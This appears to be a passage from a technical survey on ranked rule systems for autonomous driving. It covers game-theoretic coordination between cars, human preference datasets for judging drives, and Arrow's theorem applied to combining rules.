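Each car's score has three digits, one per property, with the most important first. A 1 means that the car satisfies the property. Y's digits are consistent with ranking safety first, then no deadlock, then lawfulness. X satisfies its first two properties unless there is a crash. It satisfies its third, presumably something like quick progress, only if it accelerates safely. With one property in each rank, the function W orders these scores as binary numbers.

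| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| X moves | X: (1,1,0) = 6; Y: (1,0,1) = 5 | X: (1,1,0) = 6; Y: (1,1,0) = 6 |
| X accelerates | X: (1,1,1) = 7; Y: (1,0,1) = 5 | X: (0,0,0) = 0; Y: (0,0,0) = 0 |

An outcome is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if neither car can do better by changing only its own action. Checking the four outcomes in turn:

- *X moves, Y stays.* X could raise its score from 6 to 7 by accelerating, so this is not stable.
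- *X moves, Y passes.* X would drop from 6 to 0 by accelerating, and Y from 6 to 5 by staying, so this is stable.
- *X accelerates, Y stays.* X would drop from 7 to 6 by merely moving, and Y from 5 to 0 by passing, so this is stable.
- *X accelerates, Y passes.* Either car could avoid the crash by changing its action, so this is not stable.

The paper gives (1,0,1) as 3, although 101 in binary is 5. The slip doesn't affect the result, because Y's score for staying is compared only with 6 and 0, and both 3 and 5 lie between them.

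Because there are two stable outcomes, the cars face a coordination problem even if each knows the other's ranking. X does better if Y waits, and Y does better if X doesn't accelerate. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the cars communicate or follow a convention. They also note that each car can rule out a crash by being cautious, X by keeping its speed and Y by staying where it is.

If both cars are cautious, however, they score 6 and 5, and either could have scored higher without lowering the other's score. A planner that predicts the other car will be cautious can therefore score higher by being bold, but if both planners act on this prediction, the cars crash. It is unclear whether either car would be to blame, since neither action alone makes a collision inevitable.

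### Two views of a traffic light

Phan-Minh and colleagues also describe a crash between cars that have the same priorities but different information. Cars X and Y are approaching an intersection on a yellow light. X's system wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red, and X plans as if Y had made the same prediction. Y correctly predicts that the light will stay yellow long enough, and plans as if X had predicted this too. The digits now appear to stand for safety, lawfulness and getting through the intersection. The table gives X's score before Y's.

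| Outcome | As X sees it: light about to turn red | As Y sees it: light stays yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| X slows, Y keeps moving | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| X keeps moving, Y slows | 5, 6 | 7, 6 |
| Both keep moving | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

In X's version, the only stable outcome is for both cars to slow down. In Y's version, the only stable outcome is for both to keep moving. So X slows down, Y keeps moving, and they collide. (The paper again prints 3 where the table has 5, and again this changes nothing.)

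Phan-Minh and colleagues attribute the collision to the perception error, but the error was harmful only because each car also assumed that the other saw the same light. If X had allowed for the possibility that Y would keep moving, it would have driven on, because by its own scores driving on was worth 5 whatever Y did, while slowing down could be worth only 2. X would have run a light that it expected to be red, and nobody would have been hurt. Y could also have prevented the crash by slowing down, which was worth 6 in every case.

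Each car followed its own ranking, based on how it understood the scene. Whether either car was to blame depends on whether an investigator judges the guarantee by the car's predictions or by the actual state of the light. Phan-Minh and colleagues don't specify which to use.

### When stable outcomes exist

Some groups of vehicles have no stable outcome. Suppose a car and a truck share a road with two lanes in their direction. The truck saves fuel by driving behind the car, but the car's passengers dislike having a truck behind them. The car does better by changing lanes whenever the two are in the same lane, and the truck does better by changing lanes whenever they are in different ones. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, but his proof uses average scores, and a ranking alone has no scores to average.

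*Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) identifies a class of games that avoids this problem. All drivers share one collision score and rank it first. Each driver also has lower-ranked personal scores that depend only on that driver's own trajectory.

If each car has finitely many trajectories, at least one combination of trajectories is stable, meaning that no car can do better by changing only its own. One such combination has the lowest collision score and, among ties, the lowest sum of personal costs. To do better, a car would have to lower the shared collision score, or leave it unchanged and lower its own personal costs. The second change would also lower the sum, because the other cars' personal costs would stay the same. Either change would therefore produce a combination better than the best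 one, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that if the cars take turns improving their own trajectories, they eventually stop at a stable combination.

The truck and the car fall outside this class because the passengers' discomfort depends on what the truck does. The debris game fits the class but still has two stable outcomes. Choosing the one with the lower sum of personal costs requires deciding how much of X's lost speed counts the same as one wait for Y, which sets a weight between two cars instead of between two rules. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) uses such sums to bound how inefficient a stable outcome can be. Finding a stable outcome also takes time. Miller and Mitra note in *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences* that calculating even one car's best reply generally means solving a non-convex optimization problem.

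### What refining a ranking does

Zanardi and co-authors later studied games in which each player's priorities are partially ordered, as in a rulebook. *Posetal Games* (2021) (from "poset", short for partially ordered set) gives two conditions that each guarantee a stable outcome when every player has finitely many actions. An outcome is stable if no player can switch to an action that is strictly better under its own ranking. Switching to an incomparable action doesn't count as an improvement, so games whose rankings leave many actions incomparable tend to have many stable outcomes.

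The paper also shows that when players refine their rankings, some stable outcomes may disappear but no new ones can appear. An outcome is unstable if some player has a strictly better action available. A refinement keeps every strict preference, so that action is still strictly better and the outcome is still unstable.

In the debris game, suppose the official ranking puts safety first for both cars, doesn't rank lawfulness against freedom from deadlock, and ignores how fast X goes. Every outcome except the crash is then stable. X's manufacturer adds a lowest-priority rule that favours either quick progress or steady speed, and Y's manufacturer decides whether lawfulness or freedom from deadlock comes first.

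| X's added rule | Y's higher priority | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick progress | No deadlock | X moves and Y passes; X accelerates and Y stays |
| Quick progress | Lawfulness | X accelerates and Y stays |
| Steady speed | No deadlock | X moves and Y passes |
| Steady speed | Lawfulness | X moves and Y stays |

The crash is never stable, as the theorem requires, but it can still happen when each planner has the wrong ranking for the other car. Suppose X favours quick progress and Y puts freedom from deadlock first, as in the top row. If X's planner expects Y to put lawfulness first, X accelerates, as in the second row. If Y's planner expects X to favour steady speed, Y passes, as in the third row. Each action is part of a different outcome that the official ranking allows, and together they cause the crash.

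Refinement can also remove every stable outcome. If the car and the truck had only a shared rule against collisions, all four combinations of lanes would be stable, but none would remain stable once one manufacturer added a rule for passenger comfort and the other added one for fuel economy.

### Letting each manufacturer complete the ranking

In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) apply the refinement theorem to this division of labour. They call a combination of actions legal if each vehicle breaks the law as little as possible, given what the others do. If every manufacturer only refines the legal ranking, every stable outcome is legal, and manufacturers can keep their own priorities secret.

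Lercher and colleagues propose *belief play* to make the vehicles settle on the same outcome. Each vehicle lists the stable outcomes, using its own full ranking and only the known priorities of the others, such as those in the official ranking. It broadcasts its list, and the vehicles choose from the outcomes that appear on every list. Suppose X favours steady speed and Y puts lawfulness first. X's list contains "X moves, Y stays" and "X moves, Y passes". Y's list contains "X moves, Y stays" and "X accelerates, Y stays". The only outcome on both lists is "X moves, Y stays", which is also the stable outcome in the bottom row of the table.

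The method works because each vehicle can check its own part exactly and never rejects an outcome by assuming that another vehicle has a priority it doesn't have. The planners in the crash made that mistake. In their case, belief play would leave two outcomes on both lists, so the cars would also need a public criterion for choosing between them.

Lercher and colleagues tested the approach on ships, in seven encounters with up to four vessels. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of vessels, so they also tried a method in which each vessel in turn replaces its part of a joint plan with its best response to the rest. The plan settled within about three rounds, but finding an outcome as good as the best one sometimes took up to 20 different starting points. In general, the plan may never settle, in which case the car and the truck would keep changing lanes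 forever.

They also call a vehicle a defector if its action was not a legal best reply to what the others did. An outsider can check this without knowing any vehicle's private priorities. This test is easier to apply than the blame test of Phan-Minh and colleagues, but it is harsh when vehicles haven't agreed on a plan. In the debris crash, both cars would be at fault under this test, because each could have avoided the collision if it had known what the other was about to do.

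The guarantee about legality holds only under three conditions. Every vehicle must refine the official ranking, which human drivers might not do. The vehicles must also agree on what each combination of actions would lead to, which they did not at the traffic light. Finally, manufacturers must use only additions that keep every strict preference. The additions that Phan-Minh and colleagues call proper don't always do this, so they could stabilize an outcome that the governing body had excluded.

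Even if all these conditions hold, the cars need to coordinate. In *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, Cai (2021) acknowledges that cars with ranked rules are "not necessarily coordinated" and adds the shared turn-taking protocol that Cai and colleagues used to prove that cars never collide.

A regulator could also close the gaps that cause trouble. Suppose the official ranking required a car whose lane is blocked to wait for oncoming traffic, and put this just below safety. Y would then stay, whichever of the other two properties its manufacturer preferred. X could keep its speed or accelerate without risking a crash, so Y wouldn't need to know what X's manufacturer had chosen.

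## What people prefer when they compare drives

A regulator that writes an official ranking, or a manufacturer that completes one, may want to know whether it matches what people consider good driving. They can test this by showing people two drives through the same scene, asking which is better, and counting how often the answers agree with the ranking.

### The Reasonable Crowd

The main public data for this check come from Motional, a self-driving company that grew out of nuTonomy. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) covers 576 drives through 92 simulated traffic scenarios. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 65 annotators watched pairs of videos and picked the drive that seemed more reasonable. They made 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Annotators had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North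 America, have a good record on the site and pass a test with easy pairs.

Unlike the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car should kill, the videos mostly show ordinary driving. The weather is always sunny, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. Many of the drives are deliberately imperfect. The car breaks an average of four rules per drive, and it breaks none in only about 4% of drives.

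Helou and colleagues scored each drive on 14 rules, none of which covers comfort or progress. Some cover collisions with people and with vehicles, staying on the road, clearance from pedestrians on and off the road, slowing visibly for people in the car's path, yielding, and driving on the correct side. The others cover clearance from parked cars and from vehicles to the right, left and front, the speed limit, and staying in lane.

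To get one answer per pair, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every drive a score s such that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

If eight annotators prefer drive A and two prefer drive B, those votes alone imply a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The model fits the scores to all the votes together, and the drive with the higher score in each pair counts as the right answer. Almost every pair therefore has a right answer, even when the annotators split evenly, and these answers can't form a cycle, even if the majority votes do.

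### A rulebook against learned models

Motional's experts wrote a rulebook for the 14 rules without seeing the annotations. It ranks any collision as worse than any other violation, and hitting a person as worst of all. It leaves four pairs of rules unranked, such as clearance on the left and clearance on the right.

The rulebook did not rank either drive above the other in 118 pairs. Most of these involved a trade-off between clearance on one side and clearance on the other. In the rest, neither drive broke a rule, so the drives were tied rather than incomparable. The rulebook matched the answer key on 78.9% of the other 1,564 pairs. To cover the unranked pairs, the researchers used a *decision tree* trained on the annotations, which applies a short series of yes-or-no questions to the violation scores.

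The researchers compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the annotations. One was a decision tree on its own, another was a *random forest*, in which many trees vote, and a third was logistic regression, which computes a weighted score using weights learned from the human choices. They tested each model on scenarios it had not trained on.

| Annotators on the majority side | Pairs | Random forest | Weighted score | Rulebook with tree | Tree alone |
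|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 76.4% |

The overall figures vary by 2 to 4 points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the weighted score and the rulebook did about equally well. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether weights or strict priorities describe people's judgements better.

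The median annotator agreed with the answer key 84.1% of the time. A model could in principle score higher than that, or even match every answer, but the answers on close pairs depend partly on chance. If 55% of all drivers would prefer one video, a panel of 24 would still favour the other about a quarter of the time, and it would be unreasonable to expect a ranking to predict those cases.

The rulebook with the tree also missed about 13% of the pairs on which more than 90% of annotators agreed, so disagreement among annotators doesn't explain all its errors. These misses cover about 100 pairs, or roughly a quarter of all its mismatches.

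A model with high overall accuracy can also make serious mistakes. In one pair, the car hits a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that video as better, but both the random forest and the weighted score ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Only about 14% of the pairs include any collision, and collisions with people are rarer still, so getting them wrong barely lowers a model's accuracy. If 17 of the 1,682 pairs posed this choice, missing all of them would lower accuracy by about one percentage point. Helou and colleagues note that they could have given collisions more weight in training, but then someone has to decide how much more.

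### What the mismatches revealed

Several mismatches came from the rules' scores rather than their priorities. In one scenario, the rulebook ranked a drive higher because it changed lanes to keep away from pedestrians beside the road. All 14 annotators preferred the drive without the lane change, which suggests that the rule required too much clearance. In another, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that broke the clearance rule for pedestrians on the road more severely, because the alternative was much faster. The researchers concluded that the required clearance should grow more steeply with speed. A crosswalk scene showed that the rulebook had no rule about giving way to people crossing.

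One case counts against the strict priority itself. The car could either pass very close to a vehicle on its right or go slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks driving on the correct side above clearance on the right, so it favoured the close pass. All 14 annotators chose the drive that went onto the wrong side.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn, one of the paper's authors, later added risk thresholds to rulebooks, which would allow this. Swapping the ranking of the two rules would also fit this case, but the car might then drive far into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres of clearance. Annotators would have to compare a range of small and large violations to show which change is better.

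### A second rulebook on the same data

The ScenicRules benchmark of Chang and colleagues uses 19 rules, some of them from the Reasonable Crowd list. Because 19 rules have so many possible orders, the researchers sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. If one group outranks another, so does every rule in it. The groups are:

- safety-critical rules,
- road compliance,
- rules that make traffic safer and smoother,
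- precautions against foreseeable risks,
- rules that make the car predictable to others ("social interpretability"),
- progress,
- comfort.

Seven groups have only 5,040 total orders, and a designer can change the ranking by moving a whole group.

The researchers tested the first five groups on the Reasonable Crowd data, with predictability ranked above precautions. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so the human choices don't show where those two should rank. The rulebook matched 80.9% of the answers, and 81.8% after the researchers tuned thresholds such as the required clearance. That is slightly better than the earlier rulebook with its tree, but the difference is within the variation between test splits.

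Changing how the rules were scored had a modest effect on accuracy. Judging the correct side of the road by the car's centre alone lowered agreement with the annotators from 81.0% to 79.0%. A different method of sorting nearby vehicles raised it slightly, to 81.6%, but often changed which rule decided a comparison. The annotators picked a video without saying why, so we can't determine from their choices which rule should decide. Helou and colleagues recommend that future studies ask for a comment with each choice.

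Chang and colleagues also looked for the best ranking for each scenario, keeping the safety-critical group on top and reordering the other four. This raised the match to 86.0%, which they take as evidence that people's priorities depend on context. Context probably matters, but the gain overstates how much. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs, so the best order will partly fit chance results. The 86.0% is also the highest match any of those orders could reach on the data used to choose them, not a result from new scenes.

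Even with a separate order of the four groups for every scenario, about 14% of the answers didn't match. These mismatches must come from something other than the order of the groups, such as the scores, missing rules, the order within groups or noise in the answers.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default ranking favoured evasive moves such as a lane change, but most annotators wanted the car to stay on course. Putting predictability above the safety-enhancing rules makes the ranking match their preference. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't hold the car responsible for being too close to pedestrians who approached it. In that case, it would be better to split the clearance rule by who caused the violation, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions. The two changes would lead to different behaviour in other scenes.

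### Testing driving software against the ranking

Chang and colleagues then used the 19 rules to look for failures in the hand-written planner and the trained one. They chose 200 common traffic situations and rebuilt 27 near-accidents from collision reports filed in California. For each situation, search software tried 30 variations of details such as the other cars' speeds, using earlier results to look for worse failures.

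The trained planner broke every rule at least once, and the hand-written planner broke all but one rule. In common situations with pedestrians, the search found 291 different combinations of broken rules for the hand-written planner and 350 for the trained one. The hand-written planner's average error value was lower than the trained planner's in these situations (0.124 against 0.161) but higher in near-accidents with pedestrians or cyclists (0.265 against 0.105).

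In one scenario, the car was going straight through an intersection when an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path. During one run, the car failed to yield and hit the other vehicle. In another, it swerved and avoided a crash, but left the road and drove on the wrong side. Both runs broke three rules, so counting violations gives them the same score, but a ranking with collisions at the top rates the run without a crash as better.

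These results don't show how often either planner would fail in ordinary driving, because the search was designed to find failures. The planners are also simple research programs, not commercial driving software.

### Ratings as a score for driving software

Since 2025, researchers have also used human ratings to grade or train software that drives directly from camera images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's set of 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each rated scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second trajectories and score them from 0 to 10.

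A trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several problems occur together. Taken literally, this weighted score surprisingly deducts as much for one safety violation as for unnecessary braking and inefficiency together. A trajectory with a single safety violation gets 8, although 6 already counts as safe and feasible. Raters may not apply the scheme so literally, but then the published deductions don't fully explain their scores.

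The software under test proposes its own trajectory, which gets a Rater Feedback Score according to how close it comes to the rated ones. For a rated trajectory with score s, the result is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where d is the distance between the two trajectories divided by the allowed distance. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or more, the allowed distance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. The larger of the two ratios counts. The method takes the best result among the three rated trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises any total below 4 to 4.

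Suppose the software follows a trajectory rated 10 but is 1.5 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds. It then scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If it is back within the allowed distance after 5 seconds, it scores 10, and the average of the two scores is 6.6.

The tolerances make the score too coarse for close conflicts. A car can be 4 metres further along after 3 seconds without losing a point, which could be enough to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. The minimum score of 4 also hides severity, because a harmless trajectory that nobody rated gets the same score as a head-on crash.

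On Waymo's public leaderboard, Poutine, which used this score as its training reward, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, reached 7.56. The two programs also trained on different data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues found that staying close to the recorded drive often doesn't earn a high rating, which supports asking people to rate drives instead of only copying how they drive.

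### Teaching a model when a rule applies

Two projects involving researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA tested whether NAVSIM v2's score matches human judgement. One of them, *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared recorded human drives with computer-generated alternatives, using pairs that traded lane keeping against progress or differed only in progress. The score matched the human preference in 41.4% of 1,166 test pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. However, the researchers had deliberately looked for the kinds of scene in which the score seemed to fail.

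The researchers then trained a *vision-language model*, which takes in both images and text, to choose between the drives. Its choices matched 76.0% of the annotator's preferences. Always choosing the recorded human drive would have matched 78.2%, because the annotator preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The model wasn't told which drive was human, but it could have learned to recognize human-like driving instead of weighing lane keeping against progress. Its answer also changed in about 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two drives.

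The paper's main author provided all the test preferences and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether other people would agree.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 33,577 two-second clips from recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on the NAVSIM rules. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in context, and called only 15.3% of the clips failures. People evidently accept many departures from these rules, at least as NAVSIM measures them.

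DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to identify which of seven rules apply in a scene, then averages the scores for those rules only. Given a randomly chosen reasonable clip and a randomly chosen unreasonable one, it scores the reasonable clip higher 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the NAVSIM score. It was also 6.5 percentage points more accurate than DriveCritic on a cleaned-up set of DriveCritic's pairs.

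In training, Sun and colleagues treat a rule as irrelevant if people call a drive reasonable even though it breaks the rule. But a rule can still matter when a more important one overrides it. For example, a car that crosses the line to avoid a fallen rider should cross no further than it needs to. A rulebook keeps that preference, but it is lost when the model switches off the lane rule. The model can also switch off the collision rule, and nobody can check in advance when it will.

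*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes using human choices more directly. Annotators would pick the more ethically appropriate of two drives, and a Bradley–Terry model would turn their choices into a reward for training. Because the reward is a single number, the software would again trade all concerns against each other at rates nobody wrote down.

### Why a preferred drive may not be a safe one

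A video shows only one outcome, but a planner has to choose before the outcome happens. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car that drives past pedestrians at full speed hits someone once in a thousand drives. In the other 999 videos, it looks smooth and efficient, while a car that brakes hard looks overly cautious. Annotators who watch one video of each would probably prefer the faster car, whatever they think of the risk. Waymo's raters can see what the other road users did next, so they may forgive a risk that turned out well.

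The annotators also had nothing at stake. They couldn't feel hard braking, had trouble judging speed from a simulation, and sometimes couldn't tell whether the car had hit anything. Some of the five people who preferred the collision with the pedestrian may not have noticed it.

Requiring annotators to have driven 20,000 miles makes sense for judging driving skill, but it excludes people who only walk or cycle, whom several of the rules are meant to protect. All 14 annotators may have found the lane change around pedestrians excessive because drivers are used to leaving a smaller gap. A developer would need crash and near-miss records to find out whether that gap is safe.

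Even if people judged the risks accurately, their preferences wouldn't settle what the car should do. Most people might prefer cars that put their passengers first, and a regulator could still have good reason to forbid such cars.

### Priorities that almost nobody shares

These objections apply less when nearly all annotators disagree with a ranking. If 14 people chose between two videos at random, they would all pick the same one only about once in 8,000 times. When every annotator rejects the ranking's choice, the disagreement probably has a cause other than chance, such as a bad threshold, a missing rule, a misleading video or a priority that people don't accept.

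The same check works on learned models. The 29 annotators who preferred the collision with the vehicle revealed a priority in the random forest that was not apparent from its high accuracy. A developer could collect such cases by generating scenes in which two models with similar accuracy make different predictions about a severe collision.

A developer may still reject the annotators' preference, for example because crash data show that a popular manoeuvre is dangerous. The developer would then be defending a specific choice between two videos that anyone can watch. The method helps much less with the 326 pairs on which no more than 70% of annotators agreed, because many annotators would disagree with either answer.

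## Combining the rankings of people and criteria that disagree

If people disagree about which requirement matters more, a regulator could ask each of them to rank the requirements and then combine the rankings. The obvious method is a majority vote on each pair of requirements, but the results may not form a ranking.

Suppose a panel has to rank three goals for a car: cutting an already low collision risk further, obeying the law, and making progress.

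| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Collision risk | Lawfulness | Progress |
| Ben | Lawfulness | Progress | Collision risk |
| Chloe | Progress | Collision risk | Lawfulness |

Each of these rankings is defensible. Ben, for example, may think the law already keeps risk low enough. Collision risk beats lawfulness by two votes to one, lawfulness beats progress, and progress beats collision risk. Every goal loses to another, so the panel has no first choice. If the chair holds a vote on two goals and then a vote between the winner and the third, the goal left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

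The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a method for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works for any rankings that people submit.
- It always produces a weak order.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the combined ranking does too.
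- The combined order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- There is no *dictator*, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions if there are at least three options.

The Borda count, for instance, gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up, so it always produces a weak order. But it violates independence, which gives people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose three companies rank four rules, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Two put clearance first and lawfulness second, and the third puts lawfulness first and clearance second. Clearance wins by 11 points to 10. If the third company falsely puts clearance last, lawfulness wins by 10 points to 9.

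Even if majority votes produce a clear ranking of the rules, most people may dislike the resulting driving. Suppose one panel member puts lawfulness first, another puts collision risk first and lawfulness second, and a third puts progress first and lawfulness second. Lawfulness beats each of the other rules by two votes to one. Suppose also that crossing a solid line to pass a parked truck is both safer and faster than staying in the lane. Under the panel's ranking, the car stays in its lane, although two of the three members would want it to cross.

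### Rules in place of voters

Arrow's theorem also applies if each "voter" is a rule that ranks trajectories by their violation scores. The following scores formed a cycle in the discussion of rulebooks.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Lawfulness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each trajectory loses to another on two of the three rules. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people's own preferences sometimes form cycles for this reason.

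If each rule provides only a ranking, the other four conditions imply that one rule decides every comparison in which its scores differ. To see why with two rules, collision risk and progress, suppose a method ranks x above y when x has less collision risk but y makes better progress.

1. Add a trajectory z that is worse than y on both rules but makes better progress than x.
2. The method must rank y above z, because y is better on both rules.
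3. It must then also rank x above z, by transitivity.
4. But x beats z only on collision risk, so collision risk has decided this pair too. By independence, it does so whether or not y is available.

Similar steps extend this to every pair on which the two rules conflict. Ranking x and y as equal doesn't avoid the result, because y would still rank above z, so x would too. Collision risk would then decide every conflict, including the one between x and y. With more rules, a longer version of the argument narrows the deciding group to a single rule.

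Lexicographic comparison has an explicit "dictator", its top rule, and meets the other four conditions. Lower rules only break ties. In the table, the car takes A if collision risk comes first, C if lawfulness does, and B if progress does.

Strict priority produces bad results, such as giving up any amount of progress for a tiny reduction in risk. This is a better objection to it than unfairness, which matters when one voter is a dictator but not when one rule overrides another, such as comfort. Risk thresholds avoid some of these results by using more than a ranking, since whether a collision risk is acceptable depends on its size and not on how it compares with the risks of the other trajectories. Rulebooks that leave some rules unranked avoid the theorem differently, because they don't always produce a weak order.

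### The dispute among design engineers

Engineers have argued about Arrow's impossibility theorem since 1996, when George Hazelrigg used it to criticize popular design methods. He argued that a group of customers has no overall level of satisfaction for a designer to maximize, because there is no consistent way to combine their preferences.

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. They argued that designers mainly combine criteria, which don't vary as freely as people's opinions. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, explains that they thought nearly every engineering requirement takes one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. This would make the rankings *single-peaked*, meaning that the options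 can be arranged in a line so that each ranking has one best option and the others rank steadily lower on either side of it. Majority votes can't form a cycle if all the rankings are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd.

But there may be no way to arrange the options along a single line that fits every criterion. Gaertner gives an example with four options, a to d, in order of increasing power. The ranking is a, b, c, d by weight, c, b, d, a by power-to-weight ratio, and d, a, b, c by cost. On majority votes, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. The driving example above has the same problem, even though a lower score is better on all three rules.

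Maarten Franssen defended applying the theorem to criteria as well as people. He noted that voters usually count equally, while criteria usually don't. Gaertner thinks designers could allow for this by counting an important criterion more than once.

The philosopher Susan Hurley made a different objection: a moral criterion can rank the same options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind. She concluded that a method for weighing criteria doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings. This is convincing for a single decision, but a planner uses the same method in many scenes, where the rules can conflict in different ways. Versions of the theorem also exist for a single set of rankings, provided it is varied enough. They require the method to treat two pairs of options alike whenever each criterion ranks both pairs in the same order. A designer can reject this condition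 by letting the size of each difference count, but then needs a way to compare those sizes between rules.

In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) instead defend the Borda count. They give up independence and doubt that losing it does much harm in practice. That seems reasonable for a team comparing a short, fixed list of designs. It is riskier for a planner that generates its own options, because adding a bad trajectory can change which of the good ones wins, as happened with the reckless drive in NAVSIM.

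### Which comparisons make a weighted sum legitimate

Precise measurements on each rule aren't enough to avoid the theorem's impossibility result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that an impossibility remains if the numbers on different scales can't be compared. For instance, adding metres over the line to seconds of delay is meaningless until someone judges how many seconds of delay are as bad as one metre over the line.

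| What the designer can compare between rules | Method it supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only rankings on each rule | One rule decides wherever its scores differ |
| Sizes of improvements, such as a metre less over the line against ten seconds less delay | Weighted sum |
| Levels, such as whether being a metre over the line is worse than being ten seconds late | Choosing the trajectory whose worst violation is mildest |

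A weighted sum requires exchange rates between the rules. If one point of collision risk counts as much as two points on either other rule, A totals 3, B totals 4 and C totals 5, so the cycle disappears. The rules don't need to share a zero point, because adding five seconds to every trajectory's delay doesn't change their ranking.

Much of the engineers' dispute comes from different assumptions about whether utilities can be compared between people. Ralph Keeney, who thinks many engineers have misinterpreted Arrow's theorem, assumes they can and adds them up. Hazelrigg and Franssen kept Arrow's assumption that they can't. Both sides can be right about the mathematics, so a designer has to ask which comparisons someone can actually make.

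Weights may be legitimate over only part of a criterion's range. A designer might accept a few centimetres less clearance from a cyclist to save ten seconds, but no time saving would make up for the car's mirror hitting the cyclist. This is a reason to use weights for ordinary trade-offs and keep a strict priority for avoiding collisions.

### Counting satisfied properties

The function W, which counts satisfied properties rank by rank, seems to avoid the theorem's conclusion without using exchange rates. If all properties have the same rank, W puts x above y when more properties favour x than favour y. This is a majority vote, but it never produces a cycle.

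It can do this because each property is either satisfied or not. Such a property can't rank three trajectories first, second and third, so the rankings that cause cycles never arise. Arrow's first condition therefore fails, but W meets the other four as long as the rank contains at least three properties. If there are several ranks and the top one contains only safety, safety is still a dictator.

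The cost is that someone has to decide where "satisfied" ends. In the table of trajectories A, B and C, suppose a car satisfies a rule only if its score is 0. Each trajectory then satisfies one rule, and all three tie. If the designer raises the limit for a single rule to 1, the result is:

| Rule with the looser limit | Rules satisfied by A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 1, 2, 1 | B |
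| Lawfulness | 2, 1, 1 | A |
| Progress | 1, 1, 2 | C |

Whoever sets the limits can therefore choose any of the three winners without changing a priority or an exchange rate. Three people who disagree about priorities may disagree just as much about the limits. Another drawback is that the method ignores severity.

### Millions of votes on who should survive

The Moral Machine game is the largest attempt to find out what people want from autonomous cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

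The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which implies a split of roughly 75 to 25, since one side dies in each scenario. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion affected the strength of some preferences but didn't reverse any.

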